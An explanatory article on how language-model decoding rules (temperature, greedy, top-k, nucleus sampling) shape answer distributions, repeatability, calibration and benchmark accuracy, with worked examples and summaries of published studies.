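# Top-1 and top-k decoding: how sampling randomness affects the reliability of language model answers

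## How a language model picks each word

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that the item comes next. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses those probabilities to choose the next item, either by taking the most likely one or by drawing one at random. The random draw is a large part of why the same question can get different answers. Users can often change the rule with one or two numbers, so they have to work out which setting to use, how to measure the variation, and how far to trust an answer that comes back nine times out of ten.

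### From scores to probabilities

The vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 words, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Vocabularies contain between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026).

For each token the network computes a raw score, the logit. It compresses the text so far into one long list of numbers, holds another such list for every token, and takes the inner product of the two (multiply entry by entry, then add up). A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter: adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

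$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

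Dividing the logits by the temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens or reduces any token's probability to exactly zero.

A language model generates text one token at a time. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats until it picks an end marker or reaches a length limit, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes through the network. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given all the tokens before it. In principle, the network is a fixed function from text to logits, and randomness enters only when the software draws a token (a later section explains why the same input can still give slightly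 different logits in practice). Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

### One distribution, several rules

In this invented example, only five tokens, A to E, can come next, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. The table gives each token's chance of being picked under the common decoding rules, rounded to two decimal places.

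| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Plain sampling picks each token with the probability the model assigns it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1, divided into segments whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. Token A's segment is half the line, so the dart lands on it half the time. Greedy decoding, also known as top-1, always picks the token with the longest segment, which is A in this example.

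Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the two most probable tokens are A, at 0.50, and B, at 0.25. With k = 2, dividing each by their total of 0.75 gives 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. With k = 1, only A is kept and its probability becomes 1, so top-k sampling is the same as greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rather than a fixed number of tokens. Adding the probabilities from the most likely token down gives 0.50, then 0.75, then 0.90, so p = 0.9 keeps three tokens, and p = 0.5 or lower keeps only A. Some descriptions of the method instead require the total to exceed p, which would also keep D at p = 0.9, but in a real vocabulary the total seldom equals p exactly.

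Both methods are forms of truncation, which removes low-probability tokens before the draw, whereas temperature keeps every token and changes the probabilities. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the sum of the results. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so each probability is squared: 0.25, 0.0625, 0.0225, 0.0049 and 0.0009. Dividing these by their sum, 0.3408, gives the row in the table. A was twice as likely as B and is now four times as likely. At T = 0.1 the power is 10 and A is 1,024 times as likely as B, so as T falls towards zero the draw approaches greedy decoding.

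At a temperature of exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software has to handle that case separately. vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, treats temperature 0 as greedy decoding, turns off top-k and top-p, and returns an error if a user requests more than one output, since the outputs should be identical. Its defaults (temperature 1, top-p 1, top-k 0) amount to plain sampling. Google Cloud describes responses at temperature 0 as only "mostly deterministic".

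The order in which a system applies these settings can matter. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p, but Google Cloud documents truncating by top-k and top-p first and applying temperature in the final draw. Suppose a user sets temperature to 0.5 and p to 0.9 in the five-token example. If temperature comes first, A and B have a combined probability of 0.92, so top-p removes C. If top-p comes first, it keeps C, which ends up with a probability of about 0.07. The order makes no difference when top-k is used without top-p, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

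Ji and colleagues show that all of these rules solve one optimisation problem. At each step, choose the distribution q over tokens that maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)\,s(v) + T\,H(q)$$

where s(v) is the score of token v and H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is. The left-hand term on its own pushes all the probability onto the top-scoring token. The entropy term pays for spreading it around, and T sets the price. With T = 0 the solution is greedy decoding (if two tokens tie for the top, any split between them is optimal and the software needs a tie-breaking rule). With T above 0 the solution is exactly the softmax formula. Add the condition that only the k likeliest tokens may have any probability, and the solution is top-k sampling; swap in the nucleus and it is nucleus sampling. So a decoding rule comes down to two decisions, how much spread to pay for and which tokens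 may take part. The mathematics has nothing to say about which decisions are good ones. For that, the history is more useful.

### Why truncate, and why a fixed k fits badly

Plain sampling reproduces the model's own distribution, including the tail of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability. The tail is a problem because those probabilities add up. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance of generating 500 tokens without drawing an implausible one is then 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million.

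Top-k sampling was an early way to avoid both generic text and very unlikely words. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained models on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and drew each word at random from the 10 most likely candidates. They had tried beam search, which looks for a high-probability text by extending several partial versions at once, but it tended to produce short, generic sentences and stock phrases. Completely random sampling could pick very unlikely words, and because the model had never seen such mistakes in training, the text that followed could suffer too.

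Top-k uses the same k at every position in a text, but the number of good next tokens varies widely. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on one token. If that token has 0.96 and four poor ones have 0.01 each, top-k with k = 3 keeps two of the poor ones and raises their chances a little. After "The story begins with", many continuations are fine. If twenty tokens have 0.05 each, the same k discards seventeen good options and raises each remaining one from 0.05 to 0.33. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would keep one token in the first case and eighteen in the second. Unlike top-k, it also limits how much rescaling can raise a token's probability. The kept tokens' total is at least p, so with p = 0.9 dividing by that total raises each probability by at most about 11%.

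Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed nucleus sampling after studying how existing decoding rules affected long text. They had GPT-2 Large, a model with under a billion parameters, continue the openings of web documents, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens for each rule, and counted how many passages ended with a phrase repeating at least three times. The share was 73.66% under greedy decoding and 0.36% under nucleus sampling with p = 0.95, compared with 0.28% for human text. Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again, so a rule that always takes the top token keeps repeating it.

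Low repetition alone does not justify nucleus sampling, however, because plain sampling scored 0.22% on the same count and top-k with k = 640 matched the human figure. Perplexity separated the rules better. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. Human text scored 12.38, while greedy text was far too predictable at 1.50 and plain sampling far too random at 22.73. Top-k with k = 40 scored 6.88. Nucleus sampling scored 13.13, only slightly closer to human text than top-k with k = 640, which scored 13.82. Holtzman and colleagues object to such large values of k because the likelihood of the resulting text varies widely and some of it is incoherent.

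These findings are about open-ended text continuation by a 2019 model trained only to predict text. They explain why sampling with truncation became normal for long text, but they are poor evidence about short factual answers from a current assistant, where endless loops are rarely a problem.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical account of truncation in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of the language, which the model approximates. This does not guarantee that the text is factually accurate, because people also write false sentences, so those have nonzero probability too.

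By 2026, conversational systems usually chose words by random sampling with a temperature setting and a nucleus (top-p) cutoff. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to temperature 1.0, and that DeepSeek documents temperature 0.6 with p = 0.95 for its open-weight models. Several leading models now accept only the default settings.

### Three things "reliable" can mean

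The formulas above don't account for whether a statement is true. A high token probability means that the token is a typical continuation, and a false statement can be a very typical one. The claim that a low temperature makes a model "more reliable" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that the answers are more often correct, that they are more repeatable (the same question gets the same answer more often), or that the confidence attached to them is better calibrated. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

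Suppose the tokens in the five-token example are one-word answers to a factual question. Greedy decoding answers A every time, while plain sampling gives varying answers. If B is correct, greedy decoding is always wrong and plain sampling is right a quarter of the time. If A is correct, greedy decoding is always right and plain sampling is right half the time. Greedy decoding is more repeatable in both cases, but it is more accurate only when the model gives the correct answer the highest probability.

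Calibration is measured over many questions. If a model is right on half of the questions where its top answer has a probability of 0.50, it is calibrated at that level. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of those top answers to 0.73, but they are still right only half the time. The calibrated model has become overconfident without gaining any information, though the same change could improve a model that was underconfident. Aboulalaâ warns that training pushes a model towards calibration on whether a token comes next, which is different from whether a statement is true, and that post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, tends to inflate even the token probabilities.

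The literature uses "reliability" in both narrow and wide senses. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) follows measurement theory, where reliability means only that a procedure gives the same result on repeated trials. Reliability in this sense is a precondition for validity, which means measuring the right thing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader notion borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering. It divides the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) into consistency across runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, and it keeps all four separate from accuracy. Its score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is here the fraction of runs that succeed. An agent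 that succeeds on nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, while one that fails every run scores a perfect 1 because the score measures consistency rather than success.

Real models can also be consistently wrong. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of gene statistics and had each pick a top 20 from a group of borderline genes ten times. It compared the lists using the Jaccard index, the number of genes two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Each model gave the same list every time, so the index between its runs was 1.00. Compared with the list from the standard statistical method, the index was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude. The ranking means little now, because it comes from one dataset and one kind of task, and newer models have since replaced all three. The more lasting finding is that a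 model's consistency across runs did not show whether its list matched the reference.

*Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) treats calibration and repeatable output as separate problems, and found that its models still produced substantially different text from run to run at temperature 0.2. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models put likelihood and uncertainty into words, raising the temperature improved calibration slightly and lowered consistency considerably. Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers may therefore make calibration slightly worse, and when the model's top answer is wrong, it produces that wrong answer more often.

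## From word choices to the spread of answers

Decoding rules work on one token at a time, but someone who asks a question usually cares only about the answer at the end, and many different texts can lead to the same answer. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and each of these has its own probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sort every possible text by the answer it gives, then add up the probabilities within each group:

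$$P(a) = \sum_{z \text{ gives answer } a} p(z)$$

Here z is a complete text and p(z) is the product of its token probabilities. The result is the answer distribution, which gives a probability for each possible answer.

The answer distribution depends on the decoding rule because p(z) does. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the same sum with truncated and rescaled token probabilities, which gives a different answer distribution for each value of k or p. Plain sampling at temperature 1 gives the model's own answer distribution.

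When texts are long, there are too many possible ones to add up, but we can sample them instead. Each sampled text is one draw from the answer distribution, so the share of samples that give an answer estimates its probability. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with two models of 8 billion parameters. The difference between estimates from separate batches of samples shrank with the square root of the batch size, as expected for independent draws.

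### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes only two tokens. The first is a step of working, either X (probability 0.55) or Y (0.45), and the second is the answer. After X, the answer is A (0.40), B (0.35) or C (0.25). After Y, it is B (0.90) or C (0.10). This makes five possible texts, and the probability of each is the product of its two token probabilities.

| Text | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
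| X, then A | 0.2200 | A |
| X, then B | 0.1925 | B |
| X, then C | 0.1375 | C |
| Y, then B | 0.4050 | B |
| Y, then C | 0.0450 | C |

Adding up the probabilities for each answer gives A 22%, B about 60% and C 18%. Greedy decoding picks X, because 0.55 is more than 0.45, and then A, which is the most probable answer after X at 0.40. It returns A every time, although B is almost three times as probable. Greedy decoding chooses between X and Y based only on their own probabilities, not on the answers that follow. X leads to a three-way split, while Y nearly always leads to B.

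The phrase "the model's most likely answer" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean the greedy answer, which is A. It could also mean the answer in the most probable single text (Y followed by B, at 40.5%), or the answer with the highest total probability across all texts. Both of those are B here, but they can differ. If one text with probability 0.4 ended in B and three texts with probability 0.2 each ended in C, the most probable text would give B, but the most probable answer would be C, with a total of 0.6.

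This happens in real models. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took texts that GPT-3.5 had produced by greedy decoding and resampled the continuation at every token to see where the answer distribution changed. One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the 34th token, where greedy decoding began to write "Mia Sara", and from there nearly every continuation gave that wrong answer. An estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. GPT-3.5 is long out of date and these are selected cases, so they show that the problem occurs but don't establish how often it does.

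*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that finding the most probable whole text is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In the proof, a model writes a random true-or-false value for each variable in a logic formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the text ends there. Otherwise, the model adds one of two extra tokens at random, which halves the probability of the text. Whenever the formula has a solution, the most probable text contains one, so a method that always found that text would also solve the formula. This is a worst-case result about specially built models, and a search can succeed in particular cases.

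The most probable text is often a poor one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which almost never happens. The same survey reports that exact searches in machine translation often returned an empty text. Many good translations share the probability, so each may be far less probable than the empty text. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) still found degenerate most-probable texts in LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and argues that a tiny amount of repetitive noise in the training data is enough to produce them. The most probable answer is less prone to this weakness because it pools the probability of all the good texts that agree on it.

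### How the settings change the distribution

The table gives the answer distribution for the X/Y example under several decoding rules.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 22% | 60% | 18% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 29% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 22% | 64% | 14% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

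Running greedy decoding a hundred times on an ideal machine gives A every time. The other ninety-nine runs add no information to the first, so their agreement is not evidence of certainty, and they don't show the 60% on B.

Answers sampled with truncation still vary, but their vote shares estimate the altered distribution. With k = 2, the share of B approaches 66% as more samples are drawn, not the original 60%. C changes most, falling from 18% to 4.5%. If C could only come after X, top-k would remove it completely, and it would not appear however many samples were drawn.

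The distortion comes from rescaling at each step. After X, top-k discards the 0.25 on C and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 4/3. After Y there are only two options, so it changes nothing. Texts that pass through uncertain steps therefore gain probability relative to texts that pass through confident ones. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, show that this can reverse which of two texts is more probable, and that the distortion can grow in proportion to the text's length. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, each token's probability can rise by up to 11%, which can compound over 200 tokens to a factor of more than a billion.

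The distortion may be useful for writing, even if it biases estimates of the model's answer distribution. Gareev and colleagues also built versions of top-k and nucleus sampling that rescale once over whole texts, which preserves the model's relative probabilities. In most configurations, these versions produced text less similar to human writing than the ordinary versions did. The models tested were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

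Temperature alone can decide which answer wins a vote. At 0.5 the shares of A and B have barely moved. At 0.2, B still leads by 50% to 45%, but by 0.1 A has overtaken it. A low temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, identify the belief that it makes the most probable whole texts more probable as a common misconception. In the X/Y example, temperature 0.5 squares the token probabilities and raises the chance of starting with X from 55% to 60%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the five whole texts would instead lower that chance to 39% and raise B to 74%. Exact sampling of that kind is impractical for long texts, so Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft.

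### Small risks over many tokens

A tail of improbable tokens is hard to avoid in a long text even if it is thinner than the 3% that Aboulalaâ assumed. If it has 1% of the probability at each token, the chance that a 200-token text avoids it is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

A text of that length contains two tokens from the tail on average. For a text to have a 90% chance of containing none, the tail could hold only about 0.05% of the probability at each token.

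The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening in a recent model. A random Tibetan character appeared in an otherwise coherent chain of working. Around such tokens, the three most probable options typically had about 70% of the probability between them, and much of the rest was spread across the tail. Each tail token was extremely improbable, but there were so many that sampling could still be expected to draw one occasionally. The report's suggested remedy is min-p sampling, a form of truncation that removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

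A tail token does not necessarily make an answer wrong, though the arithmetic for tail tokens is often applied to wrong answers too. If each token has a 1% chance of being an error, that calculation makes a 100-token answer right only 37% of the time and much longer answers almost never right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) objects that a small fraction of tokens carry most of the risk, while the rest follow almost automatically from the context.

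Concentrating the risk of error in a few key tokens barely changes the reliability of an answer of a given length, but it can matter as answers get longer. Suppose a 200-token answer has 10 key tokens with a 5% risk each and 190 others with a 0.01% risk each. It has a 59% chance of being free of errors, about the same as if the total risk were spread evenly. If a 400-token answer still has only 10 key tokens, its chance is 58%, whereas evenly spread risk at the same rate per token would give 35%. So the argument depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues find this plausible but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together on one benchmark.

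Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, found direct evidence that a single token can greatly change a model's chance of answering correctly. They studied seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At each token, they generated 64 continuations and measured the share that reached the correct answer. A "cliff token" is one after which that share drops sharply, by more than sampling noise would explain. In one case, a model factorising 1,092 wrote an extra 7 where it needed a 3, and most continuations then failed.

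Sampling causes some of these cliffs. Tokens that were not the greedy choice made up at most about 5% of all tokens but 18% to 62% of cliff tokens, depending on the model. The other 38% to 82% of cliff tokens were the greedy choice, so always taking the top token would not have avoided them. Of the texts that contained a cliff, 32.4% still reached the correct answer, sometimes because the model went back and corrected itself.

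### When greedy decoding and a majority vote agree

A majority vote returns the most common answer among several samples. As the number of samples grows, it settles on the most probable answer under the decoding rule in use, right or wrong, as *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves from the law of large numbers. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound on how fast this happens. If two answers have probabilities p and q, with q the larger, the chance that the less probable one gets at least as many votes in N samples is at most

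$$e^{-N(\sqrt{q}-\sqrt{p})^2}$$

For A and B under plain sampling, that is about 1% at 50 samples, so greedy decoding and a vote over many samples would disagree on this question almost every time.

Greedy (top-1) decoding always gives the most probable answer when each answer is a single token that the model gives immediately, such as a bare A, B, C or D, because the most probable token is then the most probable answer. It also does so when the greedy text has more than half of the total probability, but a long text rarely does. Even if every greedy token had a probability of 0.9, a 100-token greedy text would have a probability of about one in 38,000.

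In longer texts, the answer distribution can change as greedy decoding adds tokens. It starts as the full distribution and ends with all the probability on the greedy answer. Greedy decoding and the vote can disagree only if the leading answer changes along the way. In the example, B leads by 60% to 22% at the start, but A leads by 40% to 35% after X. Greedy decoding can differ from the vote even when one answer has 95% of the probability, because the greedy text can be one of the many texts that make up the other 5%.

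A single plain sample is correct with the probability that the answer distribution assigns to the correct answer. In the X/Y example, if B is correct, one sample is right 60% of the time, while a large vote is almost always right and greedy decoding is always wrong. If A is correct, one sample is right 22% of the time, a large vote is almost always wrong and greedy decoding is always right.

Over a set of questions, the expected accuracy of single samples is therefore the average probability of the correct answer. That average is a poor guide to how accurate a vote would be. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, so that single samples are right 60% of the time. If the remaining 0.7 on the harder half all goes to one wrong answer, a large vote gets only the easier half right. If the 0.7 is split evenly among seven wrong answers,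 a large vote gets every question right. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) offers this as the intuition for why voting helps in mathematics, where there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.

Chen and colleagues derived a condition under which always taking the top answer is at least as accurate as sampling. It uses the gap between the probability the model gives its top answer and the average probability it gives the answers it samples. If the model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a sampled answer has an average probability of 0.54 (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), so the gap is 0.16. The condition is that this gap, averaged over questions, is at least as large as the sum of two calibration errors, one for top answers and one for sampled answers. Each error is the average difference between the model's probability for an answer and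 the true probability that the answer is correct.

The proof treats the greedy answer as the most probable answer. That is reasonable for questions about images, where most answers are one token long. When a model writes out its reasoning first, greedy decoding can return an answer with a probability of only 22%, and the condition then supports the majority answer instead.

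## Choosing a setting when only one answer will be used

A program that asks a question only once has no other answers to check the result against. Experiments on older models mostly favour greedy decoding for tasks with a definite answer. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are a different case, and users can no longer choose the decoding setting for many of them.

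### What users can still set

The table shows what happens when a request to a provider's own service includes a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The Claude rules come from Anthropic's *Migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes*, and the GPT-6 rules come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and its guide to reasoning models. The other rules come from Google's page on its latest models and DeepSeek's *思考模式* ("Thinking mode").

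| Models | Effect of a custom value |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Claude Sonnet 5 | The request fails |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | The request can fail |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Temperature and top-p work only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not supported, because reasoning can't be turned off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored, with no error |
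| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking mode | Temperature and top-p ignored, with no error |
| DeepSeek Flash, thinking mode | Temperature ignored; top-p works between 0.95 and 1 |

The entry for the two GPT-6.2 models is an inference from two rules. OpenAI tells GPT-6 users to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none", and the GPT-6.2 models reject "none".

Some older models still have the controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently accepts custom values, because Anthropic warned in November 2026 that text generated with such values might lack its watermark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to an earlier Anthropic guide. The rules also change while a model is in service. An earlier English version of DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* page ruled out top-p altogether, and Google plans for future Gemini generations to return an error where the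 current ones ignore the value.

OpenAI also doesn't let GPT-6 users request token probabilities when reasoning is on, so the only way to see how the model divides its probability between answers is to ask the same question repeatedly. Turning reasoning off on GPT-6 Sol or Luna restores both the probabilities and the temperature setting, but the user is then measuring a model that answers without reasoning first.

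An ignored sampling setting can do more harm to an experiment than a rejected request, because the researcher may not notice it. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, drops temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 and lets the request succeed. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Sonnet 5. A researcher could therefore log a run as "temperature 0" when the model sampled at its default. The same request sent directly to Anthropic would have failed, which would have alerted the researcher.

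A quick way to test whether the temperature setting works is to ask for something with many equally good answers, such as a random animal, ten times at temperature 0. Ten different animals would mean that the setting had no effect. Ten identical answers are weaker evidence that it worked, because some models nearly always name the same animal even at temperature 1.

Anthropic instead recommends guiding the model's behaviour through the prompt, and Google advises writing explicit rules into the system instruction "to improve determinism". Such rules can narrow the answer distribution. For example, a model told to round to two decimal places will stop alternating between 3.1 and 3.14. But the software still draws each token at random, so if two different answers have similar probabilities, a rule about format won't make the model give the same one every time. Even the old setting, temperature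 0, was less reliable than many users assumed. Anthropic notes that it never guaranteed identical outputs, for reasons the next section explains.

Full control over sampling settings now mostly requires running an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on one's own machines. The evidence on which setting works best also comes mainly from such models, many of which are small and old.

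### Greedy decoding against plain sampling

*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven benchmarks. The main comparison covered GPT-4-Turbo and six open-weight models with 6 to 34 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Yi-1.5. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling. The table compares the greedy score with the average sampled score on six of the benchmarks.

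| Benchmark | Questions | Samples per question | Models where greedy scored higher | Greedy minus sampling, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 805 | 16 | 1 of 7 | −2.4 to +2.4 |
| Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 500 | 16 | 6 of 7 | −0.1 to +7.6 |
| MixEval (short answers) | 4,000 | 16 | 5 of 7, one tie | −0.2 to +2.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 32 | 6 of 7 | −2.9 to +2.7 |
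| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 128 | 7 of 7 | +0.7 to +11.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 128 | 7 of 7 | +5.5 to +26.7 |

The gap between greedy decoding and sampling is largest for code, where one bad token can break a program. Llama-3-8B solved 58.5% of the HumanEval problems with greedy decoding and 31.8% on average with sampling. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested, scored only 5.5 points lower with sampling. Song and colleagues explain the small differences on multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks by noting that these questions restrict what the model can say.

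The exception was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. Sampled answers won slightly more often for six of the seven models, though for five of those six the advantage was one point or less. Song and colleagues suggest that the type of request matters. Half of AlpacaEval's questions ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging. They also consider AlpacaEval's questions easier.

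The seventh benchmark, WildBench, divides 1,024 real user requests into categories, and the results for three models partly support this explanation. On coding and debugging, Llama-3-8B scored 24.1 with greedy decoding and 16.0 with sampling, but on creative tasks it scored 42.2 and 42.4. Yi-1.5-6B showed the same pattern. Qwen2-7B did not, because its score on creative tasks also fell by about eight points with sampling.

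The effect of sampling did not change regularly with model size. On GSM8K, sampling lowered the Qwen2 models' scores by 17.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 26.6 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 7 billion. Training Llama-3-8B further on human preferences reduced the variation between sampled runs on several benchmarks, but did not always improve the scores.

These results compare greedy decoding with plain sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 1, the form of sampling most likely to pick improbable tokens. Greedy decoding did better, but this doesn't show that it beats top-k, nucleus sampling or a temperature of 0.7.

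The decoding rule can also change which model scores higher. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but lost by 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling. Someone who picks a model from a published ranking should check that the ranking used the decoding rule they plan to use.

The figures for variation between runs need more caution than the averages. Yi-1.5-9B's best and worst HumanEval runs were 27.5 points apart, but the gap between the best and worst of 128 runs will be wider than between the best and worst of 16. The standard deviations raise another problem. If a model's draws on different questions are independent, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed

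$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where a is the average accuracy and n is the number of questions. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, with a = 0.644 and n = 1,319, the limit is about 1.3 points. The reported figure is 2.5, and several of the HumanEval figures are over the limit too. Either something other than the random draws differed between runs, or the draws within a run were linked, for example by a shared random seed. The averages should be largely unaffected, but the spreads are probably wider than independent sampling would give.

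Song and colleagues also tested best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates several answers and a separate reward model, trained to score answers, picks one. With this method, models of about 8 billion parameters could match or beat GPT-4-Turbo on several benchmarks. Good answers were therefore often among the samples, but the gain depends on how well the reward model picks. They also cite a result in which Llama-2-7B reached 97.7% on GSM8K when the best of 256 answers counted. If each draw has a 2% chance of being correct, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 256 draws is correct, but a user who draws only one answer has just the 2% chance.

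### Temperatures between 0 and 1

Most users who sample choose a milder setting than plain sampling, and there is less evidence about these settings. Song and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Multiple-choice scores barely changed between 0 and 1, in line with an earlier study by Renze and Guven (2024), and AlpacaEval scores rose slightly with temperature. At 1.5 the model did poorly on mathematics and code but still did fairly well on open-ended requests.

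In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) tested whether temperature does more harm to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, than to dense ones, which use them all. Three models answered 240 arithmetic questions once with greedy decoding and four times at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.5 and 1, with no truncation.

| Model | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
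|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-7B (sparse, raw text predictor) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (dense, trained to follow instructions) | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (sparse, trained to follow instructions) | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |

Grover concludes that instruction tuning protects a model from temperature and that sparsity does no harm. The claim about sparsity has some support, since Mixtral is sparse and its accuracy was steady. The claim about instruction tuning is based on a single model without it, whose score fell from 14 correct answers to about nine. The scoring also took the first whole number in each output as the answer. OLMoE almost never followed the instruction to give only a number, so a number from its working could have been counted as its answer.

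In Grover's study, "steady" also means only that total accuracy varied little between runs. A model that got 12% right every time would look perfectly consistent even if it got different questions right in each run. The result does suggest that temperature matters less when the answer is a few digits long, but it provides little evidence about the long worked solutions on which Song and colleagues found large losses.

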